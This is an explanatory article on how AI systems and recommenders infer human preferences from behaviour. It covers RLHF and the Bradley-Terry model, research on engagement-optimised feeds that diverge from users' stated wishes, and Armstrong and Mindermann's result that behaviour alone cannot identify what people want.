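# Preference Authenticity in Systems That Learn Human Values

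## How AI systems learn preferences, and where authenticity enters

Value learning means inferring the goals an AI system should have from what people choose, click, rate or say, instead of writing those goals by hand. Recommender systems, which select posts, songs and videos for each user, learn this way, and so do chatbots that companies train on human ratings. An authentic preference is one that counts as the person's own, though philosophers disagree about what makes it so. The practical worry is that a system that learns from behaviour may learn wants the person would disown on reflection, or create new ones.

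The case for having AI systems learn their aims starts from how hard those aims are to write down. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses an earlier proposal to train a recogniser of happy faces and voices and then build a powerful system that brings about as many happy expressions as possible. The highest-scoring outcome would be a huge number of cheap mechanical figures that trigger the recogniser. Programmers could forbid mechanical figures, and then forbid drugging people, but the system would still maximise the wrong quantity. Soares compares the problem to spotting a cat in a video. Nobody can write out the rule, but a program can learn it from labelled examples, and perhaps a program could learn what people value in the same way.

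*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) points out that people care about far more than their actions can demonstrate. A system therefore has to predict most of their values from a small sample.

### Revealed, stated and reflective preferences

A person means to be asleep by eleven, but most nights she is still watching videos at half past twelve. It is unclear whether she prefers to sleep or to keep watching.

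Her revealed preference, the one an observer infers from what she did, is for more videos. The idea comes from economics. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces it to rational choice theory, which models people as acting to satisfy their preferences as fully as they can, so an economist can infer preferences from choices. Video apps collect plenty of this evidence without asking. Engineers call it *implicit feedback*, and *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) lists viewing, selecting, saving and forwarding among its forms.

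Her stated preference is what she reports when asked. At noon, she would say she wants fewer videos after eleven. Researchers can measure both stated and revealed preferences in the same people. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults first used a mock social media feed of eight posts while researchers counted their engagements. The participants then divided ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. A gap appeared when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that category one coin or none.

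People's stated interests and their behaviour do overlap. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of personalised news recommendation, 77% of the 698 readers had declared an interest in the category they clicked most. That figure somewhat overstates how informative the declarations are, because randomly reassigned interests still matched 55% to 62% of the time, depending on how they were shuffled.

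A reflective preference is one that a person holds, or would hold, after informed and unhurried consideration. The late-night viewer's reflective preference may differ from what she says at noon. She might consider how tired she has been and decide that sleep matters more, or she might decide that the late hour is the only one she has to herself and that the eleven o'clock rule was never really hers. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on consumer research to argue that people in new situations often form preferences by reflecting on them, so a researcher can't assume that she already has an answer to give. Ashton and Franklin (2022) add the meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. They call it a guilty pleasure when someone enjoys a film but wishes she did not, and the late-night viewer may have one too.

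### Turning behaviour into a score

To act on any of this, a machine needs a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designers supply the rule and the system finds the behaviour that earns the most reward by trial and error. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined inverse reinforcement learning as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Given a log of what the viewer did each evening, the algorithm searches for a reward function under which those actions would be optimal.

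An AI system cannot infer what people want from their behaviour without an assumption about how wants produce behaviour, as AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains. The simplest assumption is that people always pick the best option. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes by making the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where utility is the value the person places on an outcome. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows the person picks the best option more reliably. Under either assumption, many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

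Language models pose a further difficulty because no rule determines whether an answer to a personal question is good, in the way that the rules of Go determine who has won. Developers therefore have to build the reward from human data, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) explains. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), described in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). Developers first take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate good example answers. Human raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. In one example, a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment, and the rater prefers a polite apology with a new deadline to the advice "Just say you were busy". The developers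 use many such comparisons to train a preference model, which scores answers to predict which one people will prefer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score well.

The Bradley-Terry rule connects scores to comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Suppose A scores one point higher than B. Then r(B) − r(A) = −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that A is preferred is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.88 when A leads by two points. The same formula follows from Boltzmann rationality when there are two options and β = 1. It also follows if a person perceives each option's score plus random noise and chooses the option with the larger total, provided that the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell.

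The rule uses only the difference between scores, so adding five points to every answer's score for a prompt changes none of the predictions. A score therefore doesn't show whether an answer is good in absolute terms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the fitted model as a proxy trained from comparisons and warns against treating it as an absolute measuring device. The comparisons are also imperfect, since raters work under instructions and time pressure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

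The last stage of RLHF can turn a modest preference among raters into a near-certain choice by the model. Developers usually subtract a penalty, weighted by λ, from the score r when the model drifts from its starting point. Zeng and colleagues show that the optimal model for problems of this form multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers start out equally likely, their scores differ by 1 and λ = 0.1, the optimal model favours the higher-scoring answer by exp(10), or roughly 22,000 to 1, even though that score difference implies that raters would prefer the other answer in about 27% of comparisons. Real training stops short of this optimum, but anything the preference model has picked up from the raters, including their haste, still affects the model's behaviour far more strongly than it affected their own.

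Researchers in the field often treat preferences as a stand-in for values without arguing for it. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and judged that 82% made this substitution and 79% never defined values. Both figures are rough. The sample grew from citations of four well-known papers on training from human feedback, which biases it towards preference methods, and the annotators' agreement on whether a paper defined values was weak after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement).

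### The feedback loop

So far the person has been a fixed source of data. Once a company deploys the system, the system also acts on the person it learns from:

1. The system acts. Shortly before eleven the app queues another video.
2. The person reacts. She watches it to the end.
3. The app records her reaction as a preference for that video.
4. The company updates the system, so that similar videos score higher.
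5. The system's next action changes what she sees, and may change what she wants.

An example with invented numbers shows why a fitted preference score is hard to interpret. Suppose a company fits the Bradley-Terry model to a user's choices between watching another video and stopping. At first she continues 73 times in 100, which gives a score difference of about 1. After some months of repeated updates to the app, she continues 88 times in 100, and the difference is about 2. The app could have become better at finding videos she already liked, or she could have acquired a habit and a taste that she did not have before, and the fitted score would be the same in either case.

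Language models can be part of a similar loop. Sun and van der Schaar observe that OpenAI's large user base gives it a continuous stream of feedback for modelling what users prefer. The usual evaluations of recommenders do little to expose the problem, because they use click rates and similar measures of behaviour as the truth about satisfaction. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) criticises this practice. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) goes further and argues that recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, so its claim to serve users by satisfying their preferences lacks a foundation.

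A change in what someone wants is not always harmful. A recommender may introduce a person to music she comes to love and is glad to have found. Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis cannot separate welcome shifts from manipulative ones, because the recommender is a cause of both. They would use the person's meta-preferences to tell the two apart.

### Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences

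Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, sees advantages in using people's behaviour to guide AI systems. Machines can observe it, economists have studied it for decades, and it would let a system respond in real time without waiting for instructions. But people's behaviour gives little evidence about what they would want in some important situations, such as emergencies, because they rarely face them. Gabriel's main objections are moral, and would remain even if the data were complete.

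People sometimes prefer things that harm them. They may not know the consequences, they may be addicted, or they may discount the future so steeply that a small pleasure now outweighs a large harm later. Some people want to hurt themselves. In the mild case of the late-night viewer, an assistant that followed her revealed preference would keep showing her videos.

People also have preferences about how others live, including what they do in private, and some of these preferences are malicious. A system that counted them automatically could restrict other people's freedom or happiness. This objection applies even to authentic preferences. A man may want his rival to fail and still want it after thinking it over calmly. The preference is then as much his own as any other, but there is still good reason not to help him.

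Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than people raised in comfort. A preference formed by adjusting one's wants to restricted options is called an adaptive preference. For example, a woman who has never had a free evening may have stopped wanting one. A system that learned from her choices would treat her as easy to satisfy and perpetuate the restriction.

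Gabriel considers correcting observed choices by asking what people would want if they were rational and informed. He thinks this might come closer to their authentic preferences. But somebody would have to choose the filter for making these corrections, and fully informed people can still want cruel or self-destructive things.

These objections, together with the loop, leave three separate problems for value learning. One is misreading a choice. The viewer wants to sleep, but the next video starts by itself and the app records a preference for videos. She already had a preference, and the system inferred the wrong one. More evidence and a better model of human error should help, but only up to a point, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

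Changing what a person prefers is a different failure, and accurate prediction doesn't prevent it. The app could predict her choices perfectly every night while its recommendations changed her tastes. Good predictions might even make the change harder to notice, because a person whose habits have narrowed is easier to predict.

The remaining problem is the lack of a standard for which preferences count. Even with a complete and truthful record of everything the viewer wanted, at noon and at midnight, before and after she installed the app, someone would still have to decide which of those wants the system should serve. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) raises a harder case, in which a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and research indicates that dieting videos lead to bad outcomes for such people. The platform then faces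 the question of whether it may, or even must, override her expressed wish to see them. More behavioural data would not settle what the platform ought to do, because such data only record how people behave.

In practice the problems overlap. Suppose the app starts switching itself off at eleven, and after a month the viewer is glad of it. The app may have inferred her preferences wrongly before and now corrected the error, or a month of early nights may have changed what she wants. We can call the result an improvement only if we give her gladness some weight, and whether we should is again a question about the standard.

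## Why choices can misreport what a person wants

The company behind the late-night viewer's app earns more when she stays, but even developers who cared only about her happiness could misjudge it if they measured it by how long she watched. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modelled a platform that tries to make its users as well off as possible but can observe only their behaviour.

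One example is a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl. The guest may want more, or may be hoping the host will put the bowl out of reach, and the nearly empty bowl looks the same to the host either way. If it had held salad, the host would also see a nearly empty bowl, but a refill would probably be welcome.

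### The two-system model

In the model, a user goes through a stream of posts or videos one at a time, and two parts of her share control of the session. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2, which is deliberate and looks ahead, decides whether she stays. System 2 also decides whether she opens the app. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences.

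Each item has some value to system 2 but takes time the user could spend on something else. The value of that alternative is the outside option, W, so an item's net value is its value minus W.

Suppose the first five videos are worth 3 each, later ones are worth nothing, and W is 1. If she stops after five, she gains 15 − 5 = 10. A 6-video session gives her 15 − 6 = 9, and a 20-video session gives her 15 − 20 = −5, so she would have been better off not opening the app than watching 20. A platform that ranks sessions by engagement puts the 20-video session first.

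If system 2 made every decision, she would leave after the fifth video. A longer session would then mean that the app had found more videos worth her time, and engagement would be a reasonable guide to how much she benefited.

The full model replaces the fixed number of good videos with probabilities. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability q, so its interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each item appeals to system 1 with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. Once system 2 has had enough, system 1 keeps her watching for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs her W and gives her nothing. If v is the average value of an item while system 2 is interested, then

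average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The table applies these formulas to invented values, with v = 3 and W = 1 throughout.

| Content | q | p | Average session | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impulsive pull | 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 10 |
| Some pull | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 items | 9 |
| Longer-lasting interest, no pull | 0.9 | 0 | 10 items | 20 |
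| Strong pull | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 items | 5 |
| Very strong pull | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 items | 0 |

Two of these changes double the average session from five items to ten. One also doubles her benefit, from 10 to 20, and the other halves it to 5. The platform cannot distinguish between the two changes using session length alone.

If p rises above 10/11, the formula gives a negative benefit. System 2 foresees this, and she stops opening the app. She may keep using an app that occasionally draws her into a 20-item session that leaves her worse off, but not if she expects the average visit to do so. As p rises, engagement therefore climbs steadily and then drops to zero, as when a heavy user suddenly deletes her account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the content with the highest engagement leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero.

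Content that makes people want more can also be better content. Suppose that its value v rises with its pull p, so that v = 3 + p. The user then gains the most at p ≈ 0.55, where she watches about 6 items and gains about 11.5, more than she gets with no pull. But engagement keeps rising until p ≈ 0.94, where she watches about 20 items and gains nothing.

Engagement can mislead even when a user's self-control doesn't lapse. Suppose someone can learn to repair a tap from two videos worth 3 each. If her time is worth 1 per video, her net benefit is 4. If the platform offers only a padded version, with five videos worth 1.5 each, she will watch all five, because each is still worth more than her time. Her session is longer, but her net benefit is only 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best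 content or, like the padded videos, holds her interest longer at a lower value per item.

They also show that maximising engagement gives users close to the most benefit available if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. For example, suppose that p never exceeds 0.05, values stay within 0.1 of 3, and the best content produces sessions of five items. Their bound then implies that the user loses at most about 1.2 out of a possible benefit of about 10 when a platform maximises engagement.

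### When a click doesn't show how much someone cares

A click shows that a person preferred an item to the alternatives on offer, but not by how much. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, calculated what users could lose as a result. In their model, users don't act on impulse. Each round, the platform offers two items, and the user picks the one she values more or leaves. Everyone moderately likes the popular items. Most people mildly dislike the niche items, but a few love them. For example, if one user in a hundred is a fan, fans value a niche item at 99 and everyone else at −1, so its average value is zero.

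When fans are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement never shows niche items. If popular items have a value of 1, users already choose one of them in about 84% of rounds. If fans are 1% of users, getting them to click in every remaining round by showing niche items would hardly change total engagement. But the fans would gain so much that the average user's benefit per round would rise from about 1.9 to about 2.9.

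Besbes and colleagues propose showing each user one popular and one niche item at first, then dropping the niche items if her choices suggest she doesn't like them. For a platform that values the next round at 99% of the current one, this policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53.4%. For a platform that values only the current round, it would lower engagement by 10.6% and raise average utility by 29.3%.

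These figures describe a simplified model in the limit where fans become extremely rare and extremely keen. Nearly all of the gain goes to these fans, and most users gain nothing. The policy also relies entirely on users' choices, not on their reports of what an item was worth. The platform had not been offering people the option that would have revealed their preference.

### Comparing feeds with what users say they want

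In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's engagement ranking matched users' stated preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

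Overall, participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely responses vary). But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the chronological feed's. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17 SD).

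People's behaviour favoured the algorithm much more clearly. Twitter's internal experiments had found that engagement ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned users of the platform, by then renamed X, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. They also found that users engaged more with the algorithmic feed.

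Users rated the engagement-ranked feed slightly higher than a list of recent posts, so by their own account the ranking did not make the feed worse. But a list of recent posts is an easy standard to beat, and the algorithm barely beat it despite having extensive data on each user. The ranking clearly conflicted with what users said they wanted only on political posts. The study also covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

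Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed for each reader by keeping the ten tweets they most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

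A newer study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found a wider gap by asking about values in general. The 715 participants, American users of X in September and October 2024, reported their own values. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the posts in their feeds for the same 19 values, such as caring and tradition. The researchers compared the two rankings of values using a correlation that is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one reverses the other.

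People tended to follow accounts whose posts expressed values they shared, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own values. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

The type of engagement mattered too. Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 across the two parties, but replies did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Code that the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They haven't tested this causally, and their data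 on personal engagement cover only 961 events from 149 people, with replies making up a small share.

Their measure is also less direct than the one Milli and colleagues used. Someone can value caring for others without wanting to read posts about it, so a mismatch between her values and her feed doesn't prove that she dislikes the feed.

### What it takes to steer an algorithm

A user who dislikes what an algorithm offers could try to change it by refusing to engage. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks when this is worthwhile for the user. In his model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm maximises engagement and uses each response to update its estimate of the user's type.

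One of his examples is a person who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. The platform gets longer sessions from the singer. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her per round and the singer 8. If she accepts the singer, she gets 8 every round. If she refuses, she gets nothing now, but in the simplest case one refusal is enough for the platform to learn that she prefers calm music, and she gets 10 every round from then on.

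Let γ be the weight she gives each round relative to the one before. Accepting is worth 8/(1 − γ) in total and refusing is worth 10γ/(1 − γ), so refusing pays only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many rounds ahead she takes into account. It must exceed

r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)),

where r(b) is the reward from what she really wants and r(a) the reward from the tempting alternative. Here that comes to 10/(10 − 8) = 5 rounds. If the singer were worth 9.5, she would need to look 20 rounds ahead, although she would also lose less by giving in. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, and her record of acceptances looks just like that of someone who prefers the singer.

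This condition applies when there are too few users like her to outweigh those who want the singer. If there were enough users like her, their refusals would lead the platform to offer calm music from the start. The burden therefore falls most on people with unusual wishes.

A button that lets her signal disinterest with a little effort, such as an extra click, makes steering easier because she can tell the platform what she wants without giving up the singer entirely in the meantime. If the click takes 1 unit of effort and the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, the required horizon falls from 5 rounds to 3.5.

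Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the platform knows how each type of user behaves. Real users may not realise that they need to steer the platform's recommendations. Participants in the study by Epstein and colleagues thought that X's algorithm matched their values better than it did. Autoplay removes chances to refuse, since the next video starts unless the viewer stops it. When a user does steer, she skips songs she would have enjoyed in order to influence what comes next, so her choices become a less direct record of what she likes.

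### The defence of revealed preference

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than survey answers. Someone who watches a documentary gives up an evening, but she can tell a researcher that she likes documentaries without giving up anything. Her answer may describe the viewer she would like to be or what she thinks the researcher wants to hear. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may predict behaviour poorly for reasons like these. The moral argument for relying on choices is that an adult who keeps watching after eleven at night has decided how to use her own time. On this view, a company that overrides her decision because of something she said at noon is claiming to know what she wants better than she does.

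A choice that requires giving something up is better evidence of what a person wants only if the person weighs what they are giving up. In the two-system model, every video after the fifth takes as much of the viewer's time as the earlier ones did, but system 1 ignores that time. The data on replies raise a different problem. A reply takes more effort than a like, so by this argument it should be better evidence, yet replies matched people's stated values less well. Someone who argues with a cruel post may be deliberately acting on her values, and the mistake would then be treating her reply as a request for more cruel posts.

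Other choices support the defence. The accounts people followed, liked and reposted reflected their values. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms could also examine behaviour such as how often people return and whether they add break reminders to their feeds. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content is probably moreish. Someone who believes in revealed preference can accept all of this evidence, since it consists of choices. But they then need a way to decide whether a viewer's choice to set a timer at noon should count for more than her choice to dismiss it at midnight.

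Whether people give aspirational answers is harder to test. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from people's ratings removed posts by political opponents but kept posts hostile to them, which suggests that participants were not simply presenting their best selves. The study cannot rule out that they were still reluctant to admit enjoying angry political posts. The problem is more likely to affect the general values that Epstein and colleagues measured, because it is easy to say that one values caring.

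Whether a limit on late-night viewing is paternalistic depends on who sets it. A video platform has to rank its videos somehow, and ranking them by watch time already favours what a viewer does late at night over what she decided earlier in the day. If she sets an eleven o'clock limit herself, an app that enforces it is no more paternalistic than an alarm clock. The limit would be more paternalistic if the company imposed it because its model had classified her late viewing as impulsive, since she may have chosen to watch late after careful thought.

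## Why behaviour alone cannot identify preferences

A company that classifies the viewer's late nights as impulsive relies on a theory of how her wants turn into behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed such a theory when they treated system 2's preferences as the person's own. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that behaviour alone does not determine which theory is correct, however much of it an observer sees.

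### Three explanations of one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann explain behaviour using two unknowns. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p, which includes the person's skill, biases and lapses, turns a reward function into a policy, π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

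Suppose a woman takes cake when she could have had fruit. She may love cake and choose rationally. She may love fruit and be anti-rational, always picking the option she likes least. Or she may have no preference, and a decision process that outputs cake whatever reward function it receives.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
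| Anti-rational fruit-lover | Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Cake |
| No preference | Always outputs cake | 0 | 0 | Cake |

These explanations match three pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. The rational cake-lover is (p_g, R_π), where p_g is a "greedy" planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and R_π gives 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational fruit-lover is (−p_g, −R_π), with both parts reversed. The woman with no preference is (p_π, 0), a planner that always outputs her actual policy, paired with a reward of zero for everything.

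A love of cake sensibly explains one choice, but R_π becomes an absurd explanation when applied to a lifetime of choices. If she eats cake, boards the wrong train and walks into a lamp post while looking at her phone, R_π gives her a reward of 1 for each. An assistant that maximised R_π would help her walk into lamp posts. One that maximised −R_π would obstruct everything she did, and one with a reward of zero would have no reason to do anything.

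Her choices cannot rule these pairs out. Armstrong and Mindermann show in their first theorem that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. Their proof uses a planner that outputs that policy whatever reward function it receives. A complete record of her working life is therefore compatible with either a wish to keep her job or a wish to lose it.

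The gap also appears in the probabilities. To calculate how likely her behaviour is under a given reward function, an observer has to add up the possible planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p).

Researchers have to choose P(p), the probability they assign to each planner before they see any behaviour. Those who use Boltzmann rationality do this by assuming that the planner's only fault is random error.

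### Observing more situations

Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves the order of a person's preferences unchanged. More varied data can resolve other ambiguities, as long as the person pursues what she wants.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices. In one of its examples, a reader of serialised fiction may pay for a chapter because she enjoys it, or because she expects a better one later. Lee and colleagues (2026) separated these motives by assuming that quitting the story has a value of zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if an assumption of this kind is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

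If each action's reward is the logarithm of its probability, the model reproduces any behaviour exactly. For the viewer who continues 73 times in 100, continuing gets a reward of −0.31 and stopping gets −1.31. But if she continues mainly because she hopes the next video will be better, these rewards may give wrong predictions once the app changes what comes next.

Observing someone in different environments helps identify their preferences. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments are enough to identify the rewards up to a constant, if the same actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. They also cite van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who show that some predictions about new situations hold even when the data don't single out one reward function.

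The methods in the survey assume that people maximise their expected reward. Without that assumption, observing people in more environments doesn't help distinguish the cake-lover from the anti-rational fruit-lover, because both make the same choice in every environment.

If researchers already know an agent's reward, they can use its behaviour to infer other things, such as its beliefs. Anderson and colleagues (2025) were able to infer what professional tennis players believe about their serves because they could reasonably assume that the players wanted to win the game. In most situations, an observer knows neither the reward nor the beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions remain possible given uncertainty about an agent's whole model of the world.

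### How badly an assistant could do

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible harm by regret, which is the value the best policy would achieve under the true reward function minus the value the assistant's policy achieves. Suppose an assistant has to serve the woman one dish, and either cake is worth 1 to her and fruit −1, or the reverse. If it serves the wrong dish, its regret is 1 − (−1) = 2, the worst possible. If it tosses a coin, its expected value is 0 in both cases, so its expected regret is 1. No other strategy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

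Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2017, for systems that see only a corrupted version of their true reward:

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R).

Here π is the assistant's policy and π′ ranges over every policy it could have followed. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to an assistant that knows nothing about a person's planner, because her behaviour could then be arbitrarily corrupted evidence of her reward function. The bound concerns the worst case, so a real assistant may do much better, but guaranteeing that would require some assumption about the planner.

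### Why preferring simpler explanations doesn't help

The anti-rational fruit-lover seems needlessly complicated, and scientists routinely use Occam's razor, a preference for simplicity, to reject such theories even when they fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor does not reliably find the sensible pair, the one that matches human judgements about a person's wants and biases.

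The complexity of a pair, which consists of a planner and a reward function, is the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program for the woman's policy has 1,000,000 bits, and that each basic operation, such as applying a planner to a reward function or building a planner that ignores its input, adds at most 100 bits. A pair is compatible if applying its planner to its reward function yields her policy, so a program for a compatible pair must have at least 999,900 bits. The pair with no preference combines a planner that ignores its input and always returns her policy with a reward of zero, which takes at most 1,000,200 bits. The sensible pair can be at most 300 bits shorter than this degenerate one, and the other degenerate pairs are about as short.

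Reversing both the reward function and the planner in the sensible pair gives another pair that produces the same behaviour. The woman now dreads everything she wanted, but her planner plans for the opposite of whatever reward function it receives, so the two reversals cancel. The program is only a few bits longer.

These proofs limit how much shorter the sensible pair can be than the degenerate ones, but they don't show which pair is shortest. Even a small difference in length matters, because the usual way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so an explanation 10 bits shorter than another is 1,024 times as probable. If the sensible pair were the shortest, Occam's razor might still select it.

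Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, while the degenerate pairs don't. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument, which suggests that no simple rule derives the sensible pair from behaviour.

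This argument is weaker than the proofs. The behaviour itself is complicated, so the sensible pair may be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. If the woman's brain contains something like wants and plans, the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour might represent them. But nobody has shown that it does, and it might contain nothing we would recognise as a want.

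The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the sensible pair, and that pair would then easily be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by requiring a "reasonable" language, one in which the basic operations are short, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition. Changing the language can shift program lengths by more than the few hundred bits at issue here. Choosing a language because it favours the sensible pair requires already knowing which pair is sensible.

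Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem, because the pair with no preference runs about as fast as the policy alone. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but someone could still balance the complexity by using one of these pairs in some situations and another elsewhere.

### Assuming particular biases

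Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs normative assumptions that observation alone cannot supply, about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without a further premise. They suggest that a few such assumptions might be enough to infer the rest from data. For example, assuming that people seldom pursue the opposite of what they want would rule out the anti-rational fruit-lover, but it would not show whether the late-night viewer is weak-willed or enjoying herself.

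Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already tried more specific assumptions, allowing for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic discounting is a form of impatience in which a person divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so she prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44, more than the $3.23 for $100 in 30 days, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, she takes the $100 instead.

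In one simulation, an agent walks towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. One explanation is that it prefers the café and failed to foresee the temptation. An agent that foresees the temptation may take a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnut shop. But the longer route could also mean that the agent wanted to eat at a noodle shop on that route and didn't know it was closed.

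The algorithm weighs combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error. In one test, an agent ended up at a doughnut shop twice and at a café once. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, while a model without this kind of impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts.

The 0.59 depends on what Evans and colleagues assumed, and it rises if they give large random errors a lower prior probability. They also treat the undiscounted value of a meal as the agent's real preference and its impatience as a bias. Someone who thinks immediate pleasure is a good reason to eat a doughnut could accept every step of the calculation and still say the agent got what it wanted. The method shows that a value learner can make useful inferences once it has a normative assumption, which is consistent with the theorem.

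### Learning the biases from data

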